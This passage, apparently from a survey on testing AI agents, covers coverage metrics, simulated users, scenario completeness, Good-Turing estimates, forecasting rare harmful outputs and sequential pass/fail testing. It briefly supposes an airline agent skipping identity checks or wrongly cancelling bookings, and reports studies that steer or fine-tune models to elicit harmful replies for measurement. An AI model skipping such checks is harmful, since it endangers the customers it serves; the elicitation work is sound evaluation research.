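$$(0.80 \times 0.71 \times 0.63 \times 0.30 \times 0.50)^{1/5} \approx 0.56$$

The geometric mean is slightly below the ordinary average of 0.59. If the agent had used no extreme values, the ordinary average would still be 0.53, but the geometric mean would be zero. Bhardwaj chose the geometric mean so that a strong score on one measure can't offset a zero on another.

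Testers can count the total only for the tool, boundary and model measures. For paths, Bhardwaj estimates the total with a formula from ecology, d + f₁²/(2f₂), where d is the number of distinct paths seen and f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of paths that appeared once and twice. In the example, 12 of the 30 paths appeared once and six appeared twice, so the estimate is 30 + 144/12 = 42. If the next rollout takes a new path, the estimate rises to about 45 and path coverage falls from 0.71 to 0.69, even though the suite has tested one more path. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this can happen in small suites.

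The state measure depends on λ, the number of distinct states the tester expects, which has to come from earlier runs. Teams that use different values of λ can't compare their scores on this measure. None of the five measures reflects whether the agent acted correctly, so a wrongful cancellation adds the cancellation tool to the count just as a correct one does.

The code around the language model gives testers a more definite total to measure coverage against. This code parses the model's replies, carries out its tool calls and handles errors, and testers can count its lines and *branches*, the points where the program chooses between ways to continue. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) counted both in ten widely used open-source agents and traced which code depends on the model's output. That code made up 22% of the lines but 32% of the branches, because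 much of it decides what to do with a reply.

The developers' own tests reached an average of 44% of the model-dependent lines and 41% of the branches across the ten agents. Line coverage ranged from 5% in RD-Agent, which automates data-driven research, to 93% in the coding agent Kimi Code. Kimi Code's developers had built reusable stand-ins for the model and its tools, which made it easy to set up realistic sequences of model replies and tool results.

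Xiong and colleagues classified a random sample of 700 branch conditions to find out which decisions the tests missed. The tests covered every outcome for 26% of the conditions, some outcomes for 25%, and none for 50%. Coverage was best for conditions that handle tool calls, with every outcome tested for 38% of them, compared with 18% for error recovery and 14% for conditions that coordinate the agent's steps. A developer can fake a tool call by filling in a few known fields, but a test of error recovery has to recreate the events that led to the error.

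Most of these tests used a scripted model in place of a real one, so the figures don't show how much code a suite of simulated conversations would reach. A tester could measure that by recording the same branches during rollouts. If no rollout entered the code that handles a failed seat search, the suite hasn't tested that code, even if a scenario was meant to reach it. Even complete branch coverage wouldn't cover the language model's choices, such as whether to look for a seat before cancelling.

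### The range of real users

The values in the nine tests came from the testers' own idea of their customers. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* instead compares simulated users with records of real people. The method, Persona Policies, treats the 19 numbers that it extracts from each conversation as the coordinates of a point. If F is the set of points from the simulated users on one task and H is the set from real people, the *two-sided distance* between them is

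$$\text{err}(F,H) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\min_{f\in F}\lVert h-f\rVert + \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\min_{h\in H}\lVert f-h\rVert$$

The first term is large when some real users have no simulated counterpart. The second is large when some simulated users resemble nobody real. The coverage score rescales the sum by the average distance between real users, d_ref:

$$B = \max\left\{0,\ 1-\min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{err}(F,H)}{2\,d_{\text{ref}}}\right)\right\}$$

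In a made-up example with one coordinate, words per message, three real travellers average 4, 10 and 16 words. The distances between them are 6, 6 and 12, so d_ref is 8 and the divisor is 16.

| Simulated users, words per message | Average distance from real to nearest simulated | Average distance from simulated to nearest real | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 4 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 and 16 | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
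| 4, 16 and 40 | 2 | 8 | 0.38 |
| 50 and 54 | 40 | 36 | 0 |

If the score used only the first term, the third suite would score as well as the second, and a tester could raise coverage by adding stranger and stranger users. A fairly high score doesn't guarantee variety, because the two identical users in the first row, both in the middle of the range, score 0.75.

On retail tasks, tau2-bench's default simulated user scored 0.046 for coverage. Asking a language model for ten different personas at once scored only 0.100, so a long list of personas can still cover very little. Personas from the evolutionary search scored 0.602, close to the 0.614 for real people. The score for real people is well below 1 because the researchers had only three human conversations per task to compare with the whole reference collection.

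The near tie between people and personas isn't an equal comparison, because the search supplied ten personas per task, and ten points have more chances than three to land near each person in the collection. On a mixture of airline and retail tasks, the personas scored higher than people, 0.657 against 0.623. Handwritten instructions for variety don't always help. On coding tasks, the default user scored 0.574, and asking for ten personas at once lowered coverage to 0.347.

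A score of this kind is limited by its reference collection and its coordinates. The retail collection came from paid participants, so the score doesn't account for real customers who behave differently. The 19 coordinates describe wording and turn-taking, so two travellers who write alike would look the same even if one took two minutes to decide and the other took eight hours. The exact choice of coordinates seems to matter less. When the researchers replaced them with a general-purpose numerical representation of the text and repeated the search, the combined score for human-likeness and coverage was 0.63 instead of 0.69.

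### The operating domain and the records of it

Engineers who test automated vehicles have to show that their scenarios cover the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car should work. They usually draw these scenarios from recorded driving. The scenarios may miss part of the domain or part of what was recorded, and de Gelder and colleagues measure these two gaps separately.

For coverage of the domain, the researchers attach tags to scenarios and count how often each tag L occurs in each scenario category C. With N(L, C) as that count and n as the number of examples the tester wants,

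$$\text{Coverage}_{\text{tag}}(n) = \frac{1}{n\,|\mathcal L|\,|\mathcal C|}\sum_{L}\sum_{C}\min\bigl(n,\,N(L,C)\bigr)$$

An airline could use the same formula with its own tags and categories. Suppose its suite contains these numbers of scenarios:

| Tag | Change a flight | Claim a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Paid with points | 500 | 10 |
| Travelling with an infant | 4 | 0 |

If the airline wants ten of each, coverage is (10 + 10 + 4 + 0)/40 = 0.60. The 500 flight changes count as ten, so they can't make up for the missing refunds.

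To measure coverage of the recordings, the researchers check every moment t in the data and count the scenarios under way, M(t). With T as the set of all moments,

$$\text{Coverage}_{\text{time}}(n) = \frac{1}{n\,|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\min\bigl(n,\,M(t)\bigr)$$

At n = 1, this is the share of moments that belong to at least one scenario. Two further measures cover other road users. The first is the share of nearby vehicles that take part in some scenario. The second counts a vehicle only if it takes part while it is nearby, since a car might drive alongside without being in any scenario and enter one only once it is far ahead.

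The researchers tried the measures on HighD, which contains over 40,000 km of driving filmed by drones on German motorways. They extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. Tag coverage was 100% for n = 10, since each of the 18 tags occurred at least ten times in every category. Yet only about 75% of the moments in the data belonged to a scenario. In the rest, no other vehicle was doing anything that the ten categories described. Including a category for driving with no vehicle ahead raised coverage of the moments to 100%.

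That jump shows how easily a broad category can close a gap in measured coverage. The percentage doesn't show whether driving on an empty road needs any tests of its own. The 100% tag coverage is also limited, because the 18 tags describe only the type, position, speed and movements of nearby vehicles and don't cover rain or darkness.

The airline could use customer messages in place of moments. If a quarter of last month's messages fit no scenario category, somebody should read them. They might be small talk or questions about pets. Past messages are no guide to services the agent hasn't offered before, so for those the airline has to work from its policy and the agent's list of tools.

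### What was specified and what happened

All these measures can overstate coverage if testers count events that were planned for a scenario but never happened in the run. Of the nine rebooking tests, only test 3 is designed to combine an angry traveller with the sale of the last seat, and in that test the airline forbids the change. A good agent refuses at once, which ends the conversation before anyone buys the seat, so testers would count the pair as covered even though the agent never had to deal with it.

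Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, address this problem for driving simulators that generate their scenes with a neural network. Such a simulator reacts to the car under test, so the same instructions can lead to different events, and sometimes to the wrong ones. A request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night might produce a daytime scene with only vehicles. The researchers therefore separate three sets of conditions: those the tester requested, Ω_req, those that occurred, Ω_real, and those that occurred in plausible runs that don't duplicate earlier ones, Ω_valid. Two ratios then show how much of the request survived:

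$$C_{\text{req}\to\text{real}} = \frac{|\Omega_{\text{real}} \cap \Omega_{\text{req}}|}{|\Omega_{\text{req}}|}, \qquad C_{\text{valid}} = \frac{|\Omega_{\text{valid}} \cap \Omega_{\text{req}}|}{|\Omega_{\text{req}}|}$$

In the researchers' main experiment, 304 of 360 requests produced everything they had asked for, and the other 56 produced only part of it. On a second set of routes, 74 of 80 succeeded fully.

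The same accounting works for the nine tests. Suppose the agent refuses at once in tests 3 and 7, so the sale and the timeout never happen. Each of those tests loses the three value pairs that involve its event, and coverage drops from 54 pairs to 48, or 89%. Now suppose the impatient simulated user in test 8 hangs up without ever giving the booking code. That run is invalid because it breaks goal preservation, so its six pairs don't count either. The suite was designed to cover all 54 pairs, but these runs covered only 42, or 78%.

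Results from conversational tests suggest that such losses are common. In He and colleagues' conversations, prompted traits usually faded, and in Rabanser and colleagues' test, most faults never reached the agent. Jiang and colleagues' simulator already records some of these losses by marking a dispute that never arose as untested.

Testers should decide what counts as an event having happened before they see the results. If they drop only the failed runs that look implausible, the agent's success rate will rise. Valid coverage can also depend on the agent, so two agents may cover different shares of the same suite. For example, an agent that refuses every request will never reach the point where the seat is sold.

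### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

The best evidence comes from conventional software. Qin and colleagues compared measures on 295,624 test suites for open-source programs and concluded that t-way coverage is a valid predictor of how well a suite detects faults. Measures based only on how different the tests are from one another generally took less computation. Suite size could confound any such comparison, because adding tests tends to raise both coverage and the number of faults found.

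Cody and colleagues trained a network to recognise upright handwritten digits, then tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it belonged to a group of digits with closed loops, how dense the ink was, and the image's position on a second network's map of the digits' appearance. On images turned by 30 degrees, the classifier was right 76% of the time when every pair of factor values in the image had appeared in training, and 51% when at least one pair was new. At 45 degrees, the figures were 49% and 18%.

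New combinations therefore identified the harder images, but their overall percentage was much less useful. Between 5% and 10% of the value pairs in the rotated images were new, and this share stayed in that range while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. Accuracy did track the reverse share, the percentage of training pairs that no longer appeared among the rotated images, but that link vanished when the researchers left out the map factor. The other factors hardly change when a digit is rotated, and a coverage figure can't predict failures if it is built on factors that have little to do with them.

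Cody and colleagues measured features of the data and compared test images with *training* data. Their results support testing an agent on combinations it hasn't met before, but don't show that a suite with higher coverage finds more failures than another of the same size. They present the results as a rebuttal to researchers who had argued that coverage doesn't correlate with a network's errors on natural inputs, but that argument was about coverage of the activity inside a network.

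The evidence is thinner for agents. Bhardwaj states as a proposition that a suite with higher coverage on all five measures will detect at least as many faults on average, under certain conditions, and promises an experimental check. The experiments measured how much the agents' costs and response times varied, but didn't test the proposition. In a later comparison of testing methods, every agent passed every task, so there were no failures for coverage to predict. Tests with deliberately weakened agents are still in preparation. The proposition also isn't obviously true, because a suite that calls eight of ten tools can miss the faulty one while a suite that calls only five happens to include it.

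Xiong and colleagues provide better evidence, though only about the code around the model. They inserted small artificial bugs into the model-dependent code, and existing tests detected 34% of them on average. Another 38% were in code that no test ran, and about 26% were in code that tests ran without detecting the bug. The tests therefore missed more than two in five of the bugs they reached. A similar miss in a scenario suite would be a database comparison that fails to detect a skipped identity check.

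The researchers then built a tool, HarnessTester, that writes new tests for the unreached code. It raised coverage of model-dependent lines by an average of 26 percentage points. In the latest versions of the agents, it found 122 real bugs, 88 of them previously unknown, for about $82 in model costs. One of the bugs could have exposed users' secrets, because Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, removes passwords and similar data from its saved history but failed to remove them from nested lists.

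These finds show that poorly tested code contains real bugs, which is a good reason to look there, but they don't show that coverage is enough. When the researchers tried the tool on 250 old bugs and told it which function or class contained each one, it exposed only 43. The best competing tools exposed two. A test has to reach the faulty code, but it also needs the input that triggers the fault and a check that detects it.

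Coverage can even fall as useful findings increase. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) compared simulated pedestrians of varying sophistication. When there were few pedestrians, the more sophisticated ones covered fewer situations but more often stepped into the car's path in ways it could still avoid. The simulation ended each test as soon as a pedestrian did this, so the most productive tests were also the shortest. With language-model agents, DIVERT's search for unusual replies raised the number of tasks with at least one failure only from 78 to 81.

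A fair test for agents would compare two suites with the same number of rollouts but different coverage, and count the distinct agent errors found with each. None of these studies did that with simulated users. Until someone does, testers have good reason to investigate an uncovered combination but little basis for saying how many more failures they would find by raising coverage ten points.

### How much coverage is enough

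No coverage percentage shows that an agent is ready. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, write that "no widely accepted adequacy standard exists for agent testing". Developers instead make judgements specific to each project by collecting unusual cases, sampling trajectories, grouping similar requests, or setting a failure rate they can accept. Huo and colleagues think a proper standard would have to count patterns of tool use, trajectories, memory states and effects on the environment as well as lines of code. It would also have to allow for chance differences between rollouts.

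Developers of automated vehicles have had longer to work on measuring coverage and haven't solved it. De Gelder and colleagues explain that a United Nations framework for approving these vehicles requires test scenarios to cover the operational design domain adequately. But Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed practitioners at nine companies in six countries for *In the Driver's Seat*, and none described an established way to decide when scenario coverage or realism is sufficient. They relied on requirements set before testing, coverage and performance figures, and engineering experience. Time and money also influenced how much they tested. One company released its system in stages with a mileage target for each, and another practitioner said it was hard to know how much road testing would be enough.

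Nine interviews are too few to show what the whole industry does, and Song and colleagues recruited seven of the nine participants through people they already knew. But all nine made this decision as part of their jobs, most of them at large manufacturers, and several described the same difficulty.

Some testers stop when new runs no longer add coverage, and WM-Cov formalises this approach. But coverage can also stop growing because the simulated users keep doing the same things. A coverage figure means little unless the report also gives the factors behind it, the value of t, and whether it counts specified scenarios or valid runs. For the nine rebooking tests, "42 of 54 value pairs in valid runs" is more informative than "100% pairwise coverage". The list of the 12 missing pairs would be the most useful part of the report, because it includes the pairing of an angry traveller with the last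 seat being sold.

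## Estimating the failures a suite has not found

Even full pairwise coverage can't reveal a factor that nobody listed, such as whether a traveller needs a wheelchair. De Gelder and colleagues distinguish coverage from *completeness*, which depends on whether the recorded data and the scenario descriptions contain every relevant detail. They note that coverage can be high even when completeness is poor.

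To estimate how common undiscovered failures are, testers need a random sample of ordinary use, such as last month's conversations or scenarios drawn at random to match them.

### Situations that never came up and failures that never happened

Suppose a share p of travellers need a wheelchair. One randomly chosen traveller doesn't need one with probability 1 − p, so a sample of n independent travellers misses the situation entirely with probability

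$$P(\text{missed}) = (1-p)^n$$

If a situation affects 1% of travellers (p = 0.01), 100 samples have a 37% chance of missing it. To get that chance down to 5%, testers need at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07 samples, which rounds up to 299. For any small p they need about 3/p samples, or 3,000 for a situation that affects one traveller in 1,000.

Those 299 samples are enough for one particular situation. If ten different situations each affect 1% of travellers, 299 samples include all ten only about 60% of the time, and testers need about 525 for a 95% chance of including them all. They also need more samples if the agent fails only some of the time in a situation. If 1% of travellers need a wheelchair and the agent fails half of them, testers need 598 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one such failure.

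The same formula limits what a clean record can prove. Suppose the agent completes 300 sampled conversations without a failure. If its true failure rate were r, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)^300. The highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The agent might therefore still fail almost one traveller in 100. To support a claim that it fails fewer than one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure.

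A clean record on one scenario means even less, because testers usually repeat each scenario only a few times. An agent that fails a scenario 10% of the time has a 59% chance of passing five runs in a row. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) therefore separates measuring the overall failure rate from finding the prompts where failures are hidden. Its method ranks the prompts that have passed so far by their content and early results, then uses the remaining runs on those that seem most likely to fail.

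### The coupon-collector rule for traffic scenarios

Developers of automated vehicles need a rule for when to stop collecting traffic scenarios. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, took one from the coupon collector's problem, which concerns how many stickers a football fan has to buy to complete a set when some are rarer than others. Their rule has five steps:

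1. Sort the recorded scenarios into types, such as lane changes and emergency braking, and count how often each type occurs.
2. Add an imaginary type that nobody has seen, with a chosen frequency such as one in 1,000, and scale the other frequencies down to make room.
3. Have a computer draw scenarios at random until every type has come up, including the imaginary one. Repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws, S, that was enough in 95% of the repetitions.
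5. Stop collecting if the recordings contain more than S scenarios and no new type has turned up.

For a made-up motorway with 15 known types, the rarest at 2.5%, and an imaginary type at one in 1,000, S was 2,991. The formula for missing a single situation gives almost the same number, 2,995, because the known types are common enough that only the imaginary one takes long to find. For a made-up city where some known types were as rare as one in 10,000, S rose to 46,007.

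*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) applied the rule to HighD, a dataset of drone recordings of German motorways. A neural network sorted 9,841 three-second scenarios into 64, 128 or 253 categories.

| Categories | Scenarios needed, imaginary type at 1 in 1,000 | Scenarios needed, imaginary type at 1 in 10,000 |
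|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 |

By this rule, the 9,841 scenarios are enough to rule out an unseen type at one in 1,000 with 64 categories, but not with 128 or 253. Finer categories are rarer, so they take more data to find, while coarser ones may group quite different situations together. The researchers have no reliable way to choose the number of categories.

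Much of the jump from 3,853 to 29,986 may come from the rule's requirement that every known category turn up again, rather than from unseen types. If the rarest of the 128 categories had a single example among the 9,841 scenarios, finding it again with 95% probability would take about 29,500 draws. By contrast, 9,841 random scenarios would have only about a 0.005% chance of missing a particular type that occurs in one in 1,000 scenarios.

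The result is also weak evidence about real motorways. The researchers balanced the data so that staying in lane, changing left and changing right were about equally common, which altered the frequencies that the rule depends on. Their network assigns every scenario to the nearest existing category, so it would not detect a new kind of scenario. They also ran far fewer simulations than their precision target required, and describe the numbers as approximations.

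### The Good-Turing estimate

If some categories have only one example, the suite has probably missed other rare ones. The Good-Turing estimate, published in 1953, approximates the *missing mass*, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) defines as the probability that a new sample belongs to none of the categories seen so far. The estimate is the share of samples whose category occurred exactly once.

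Suppose testers sort 400 runs by what the traveller wanted and what the agent did, and 12 categories contain a single run. With f₁ as the number of once-seen categories,

$$\hat M = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{12}{400} = 0.03$$

Twelve of the 400 runs were the only examples of their categories, so about 3% of further runs should fall into a category that the testers haven't seen. This is because a run picked at random from the 400 has a 12 in 400 chance of belonging to a category that is missing from the other 399.

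With so few runs the estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* quotes a guarantee that the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

with probability 1 − γ. For 400 runs and 95% confidence this comes to 26 percentage points, so the guarantee allows anything from 0% to 29%. It has to hold for every possible set of categories, so the error will usually be much smaller. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) develops an estimate with less bias, but bias matters little here. On average, Good-Turing overestimates the missing mass by at most 1/n, a quarter of a percentage point for 400 runs.

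The agent may handle many of the unseen categories well, so the 3% is not a failure rate. Testers who care only about failures can count kinds of failure instead. If four kinds each occurred exactly once in the 400 runs, the chance that the next run fails in a new way is about 1%.

The number of failure types a suite has missed depends on how finely testers sort the failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into 17 broad categories and 26 detailed labels. Random samples of 50 runs contained all the broad categories but, on average, only 80.8% of the detailed labels, so a tester who stopped there would have missed about five labels. The share rose to 95.4% with 500 runs and 99.2% with 2,000. One of the slowest labels to appear was misreading a tool's output, which in an airline's agent could mean booking the wrong flight.

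### Forecasting failures from near misses

Some failures are too rare to appear in any affordable test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast them from how close each test query comes to causing one. A query that gets a safe reply on the first try may get a harmful one in a thousand tries, and the researchers call the chance of this the query's *elicitation probability*, p. Their method has three steps:

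1. Estimate p for every test query, either by sampling many replies or, more cheaply, by calculating how likely the model is to write one particular harmful reply.
2. Convert each p to the score −ln(−ln p), take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of how rare it is.
3. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in service.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a p of at least 0.1% and the worst has a p of 1%. Between these two points −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the line stays straight, −ln p falls by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

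| One query in | −ln p | Failure probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% | Forecast |

A developer planning for 100,000 queries should expect the worst one to fail about 13% of the time, even though no query in the test failed more than 1% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal curve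 to all the scores. These figures are based on the probability of one fixed harmful reply. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies and searched them for a telltale keyword, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests and drew their queries from the same source. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic and counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested, by a factor of about 60 in one case they chose to illustrate a large error.

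They trace such errors to the assumptions that the line stays straight up to the deployment's size and that the test includes the riskiest kinds of query. A kind too rare to appear among 1,000 queries may well appear among 100,000, and then the line describes only the other queries. No forecaster can correct for this if the common queries contain no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself so that its worst failures fall closer to the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

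### Estimating very small probabilities

The first step of Jones and colleagues' method takes much of the computation, since measuring a probability of one in 10,000 directly requires tens of thousands of replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this computation with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful reply to correct for the alteration. If the altered model writes a harmful reply with probability 0.2 and the original would write it with probability 0.00002, that reply counts as 0.0001 of a failure.

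The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. The experiments also show that testing only one reply per request can miss many failures. When the researchers took only the most likely reply to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

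In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the altered model instead of steering it, and test the method on events as rare as one in a billion. In their most easily checked tests, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, even counting the computation used for training. They could check such small probabilities only by using two small models and choosing events whose true rates they could work out independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens. The results therefore show that the calculation works at these rates, but not yet that it works for an agent's mistakes.

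### What conversations with users would require

None of these experiments involved an agent serving a user over several turns. To apply the forecast to the airline's agent, testers would replace each query with a whole scenario, and p would be the share of that scenario's rollouts that fail. They would also need scenarios drawn from the real mix of travellers, and a simulated user who behaves realistically even in unusual conversations.

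They would also need many rollouts, since running 1,000 scenarios 500 times each means half a million conversations. Because the line uses only the ten highest scores, Jones and colleagues suggest dropping queries once they look unlikely to be among those ten. Testers could do the same with scenarios.

Angell and colleagues describe how importance sampling would extend to conversations, though they haven't tried it. A simulated user talks to the altered agent, and each failed conversation gets the weight

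$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(x_t \mid \text{conversation so far})}{q(x_t \mid \text{conversation so far})}$$

where x is the agent's reply at turn t, and p and q are the probabilities that the original and altered agents would write it. The user's messages drop out of the formula because the same simulated user would talk to either agent.

Multiplying probability ratios over turns can make the estimate unstable. If the altered agent is twice as likely as the original to write each of ten replies, the conversation gets a weight of 1/1,024. If it is half as likely, the weight is 1,024, and one such conversation can outweigh all the others. Yang and colleagues describe the same problem within a single long reply. Both methods also require access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model couldn't use them. The weights correct only for changes to the agent. If real travellers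 sometimes take seven hours to decide and the simulated user never does, the estimate will leave out the failures this delay causes.

### Deciding when to stop testing

Testers also have to decide how many runs are enough to approve an agent. In AgentAssay, Bhardwaj replaces the usual pass or fail with three verdicts. The tester sets a required success rate and calculates a 95% confidence interval from the runs. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

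Suppose the requirement is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. The lower end of the interval is about 79% after 50 runs and 83% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 runs the lower end is just over 85%, so the agent passes.

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a number of runs fixed in advance, because each extra look is another chance to get a verdict by luck. A tester who checked at 50, 100 and 200 runs and stopped at the first clear verdict would therefore be misusing the interval. A *confidence sequence* is a series of usually wider intervals that remain valid however often the tester looks. Bayesian methods also allow repeated looks, but *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that their stopping decisions may be unsound if earlier results influence the choice of test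 items or the model changes during the evaluation.

To stop testing early, AgentAssay uses the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised. Suppose 90% success is acceptable and 80% is not. The tester keeps a running total that starts at zero. Each success subtracts ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.118, and each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.693. The agent passes if the total drops to −2.25 and fails if it rises to 2.89. These limits keep the chance of wrongly failing a good agent to about 5% and of wrongly passing a bad one to about 10%.

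An agent that never fails passes after 20 runs, and five failures in a row are enough to reject one. If the true success rate is exactly 90% or 80%, Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 runs, compared with about 100 for a fixed-size test with the same error rates. Bhardwaj's worked example gives 34 runs for the 80% agent, which doesn't match the paper's own formula.

In AgentAssay's experiments, the sequential test needed 22 runs instead of 100, or 78% fewer. Every run passed across the three task areas and four models, so the test always stopped at the same point, and the 78% reduction is for a perfect agent rather than a typical one. The experiments also don't show how quickly the test would detect that an agent had got worse. The "100% cost savings" in the abstract come from analysing recorded runs, but Bhardwaj acknowledges that testing a new version for a drop in success still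 requires new runs.

Testing more scenarios also makes a false alarm more likely. If each of 50 scenarios has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a sound agent has a 92% chance of failing at least one. AgentAssay compensates by requiring stronger evidence from each scenario when there are more of them.

### When the assumptions fail

Runs that share a cause provide less information than the same number of independent runs. Twenty scenarios with 15 rollouts each make 300 runs but only 20 independent draws of a situation, and a situation with a 1% chance of appearing in each draw has an 82% chance of being missed by all 20. The branching method in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* also makes runs within a task dependent, because several of them share their opening turns. Bhardwaj mentions other causes of dependence, such as a provider that returns stored replies to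 identical inputs, which makes the agent look more consistent than it is.

When a search chooses the scenarios, the failure rate depends on how it chose them and doesn't estimate how often the agent would fail in real use. In *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026), 19.2% of conversations failed when the simulated users had no guidance, and 82.7% failed when they followed strategies meant to provoke failures. Importance sampling can correct for a deliberate bias when testers know how likely each reply was under both the biased and unbiased models. They can't calculate these weights for users that a search invented, because nobody knows how likely a real traveller is to behave like them.

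Estimates of unseen categories can still be useful during a search. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treats kinds of program behaviour as an ecologist treats species, and uses the Good-Turing estimate to judge whether more testing is worthwhile. He tried this on six programs for a total of 8.2 months, using a *fuzzer*, which generates inputs automatically and bases new ones on earlier results. Reusing earlier results biases the estimates, but they still became more accurate as testing continued. However, they only predict what the fuzzer will find next, so they can't be used to predict what users will encounter.

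All these calculations also assume that future travellers will resemble those in the sample. OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations, for example, were less accurate when the conversations were several years old. Suppose the airline's agent passes 300 runs without a failure, and the airline then adds pet bookings, which soon make up 5% of requests. The 1% limit still applies to the other 95% of requests, but the overall failure rate could be as high as 5.9% if the agent fails every pet booking.

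Finally, the outcome check has to detect failures. If it detects only 60% of them, 300 clean runs allow a true failure rate of up to 1.7% rather than 1%. If it never detects a skipped identity check, 300 clean runs put no limit on how often the agent skips one. Testers can look for such gaps by having people read a random sample of the runs that passed. If the readers find no failures in 300 of these runs, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of passing runs contain a failure that a careful reader would notice.
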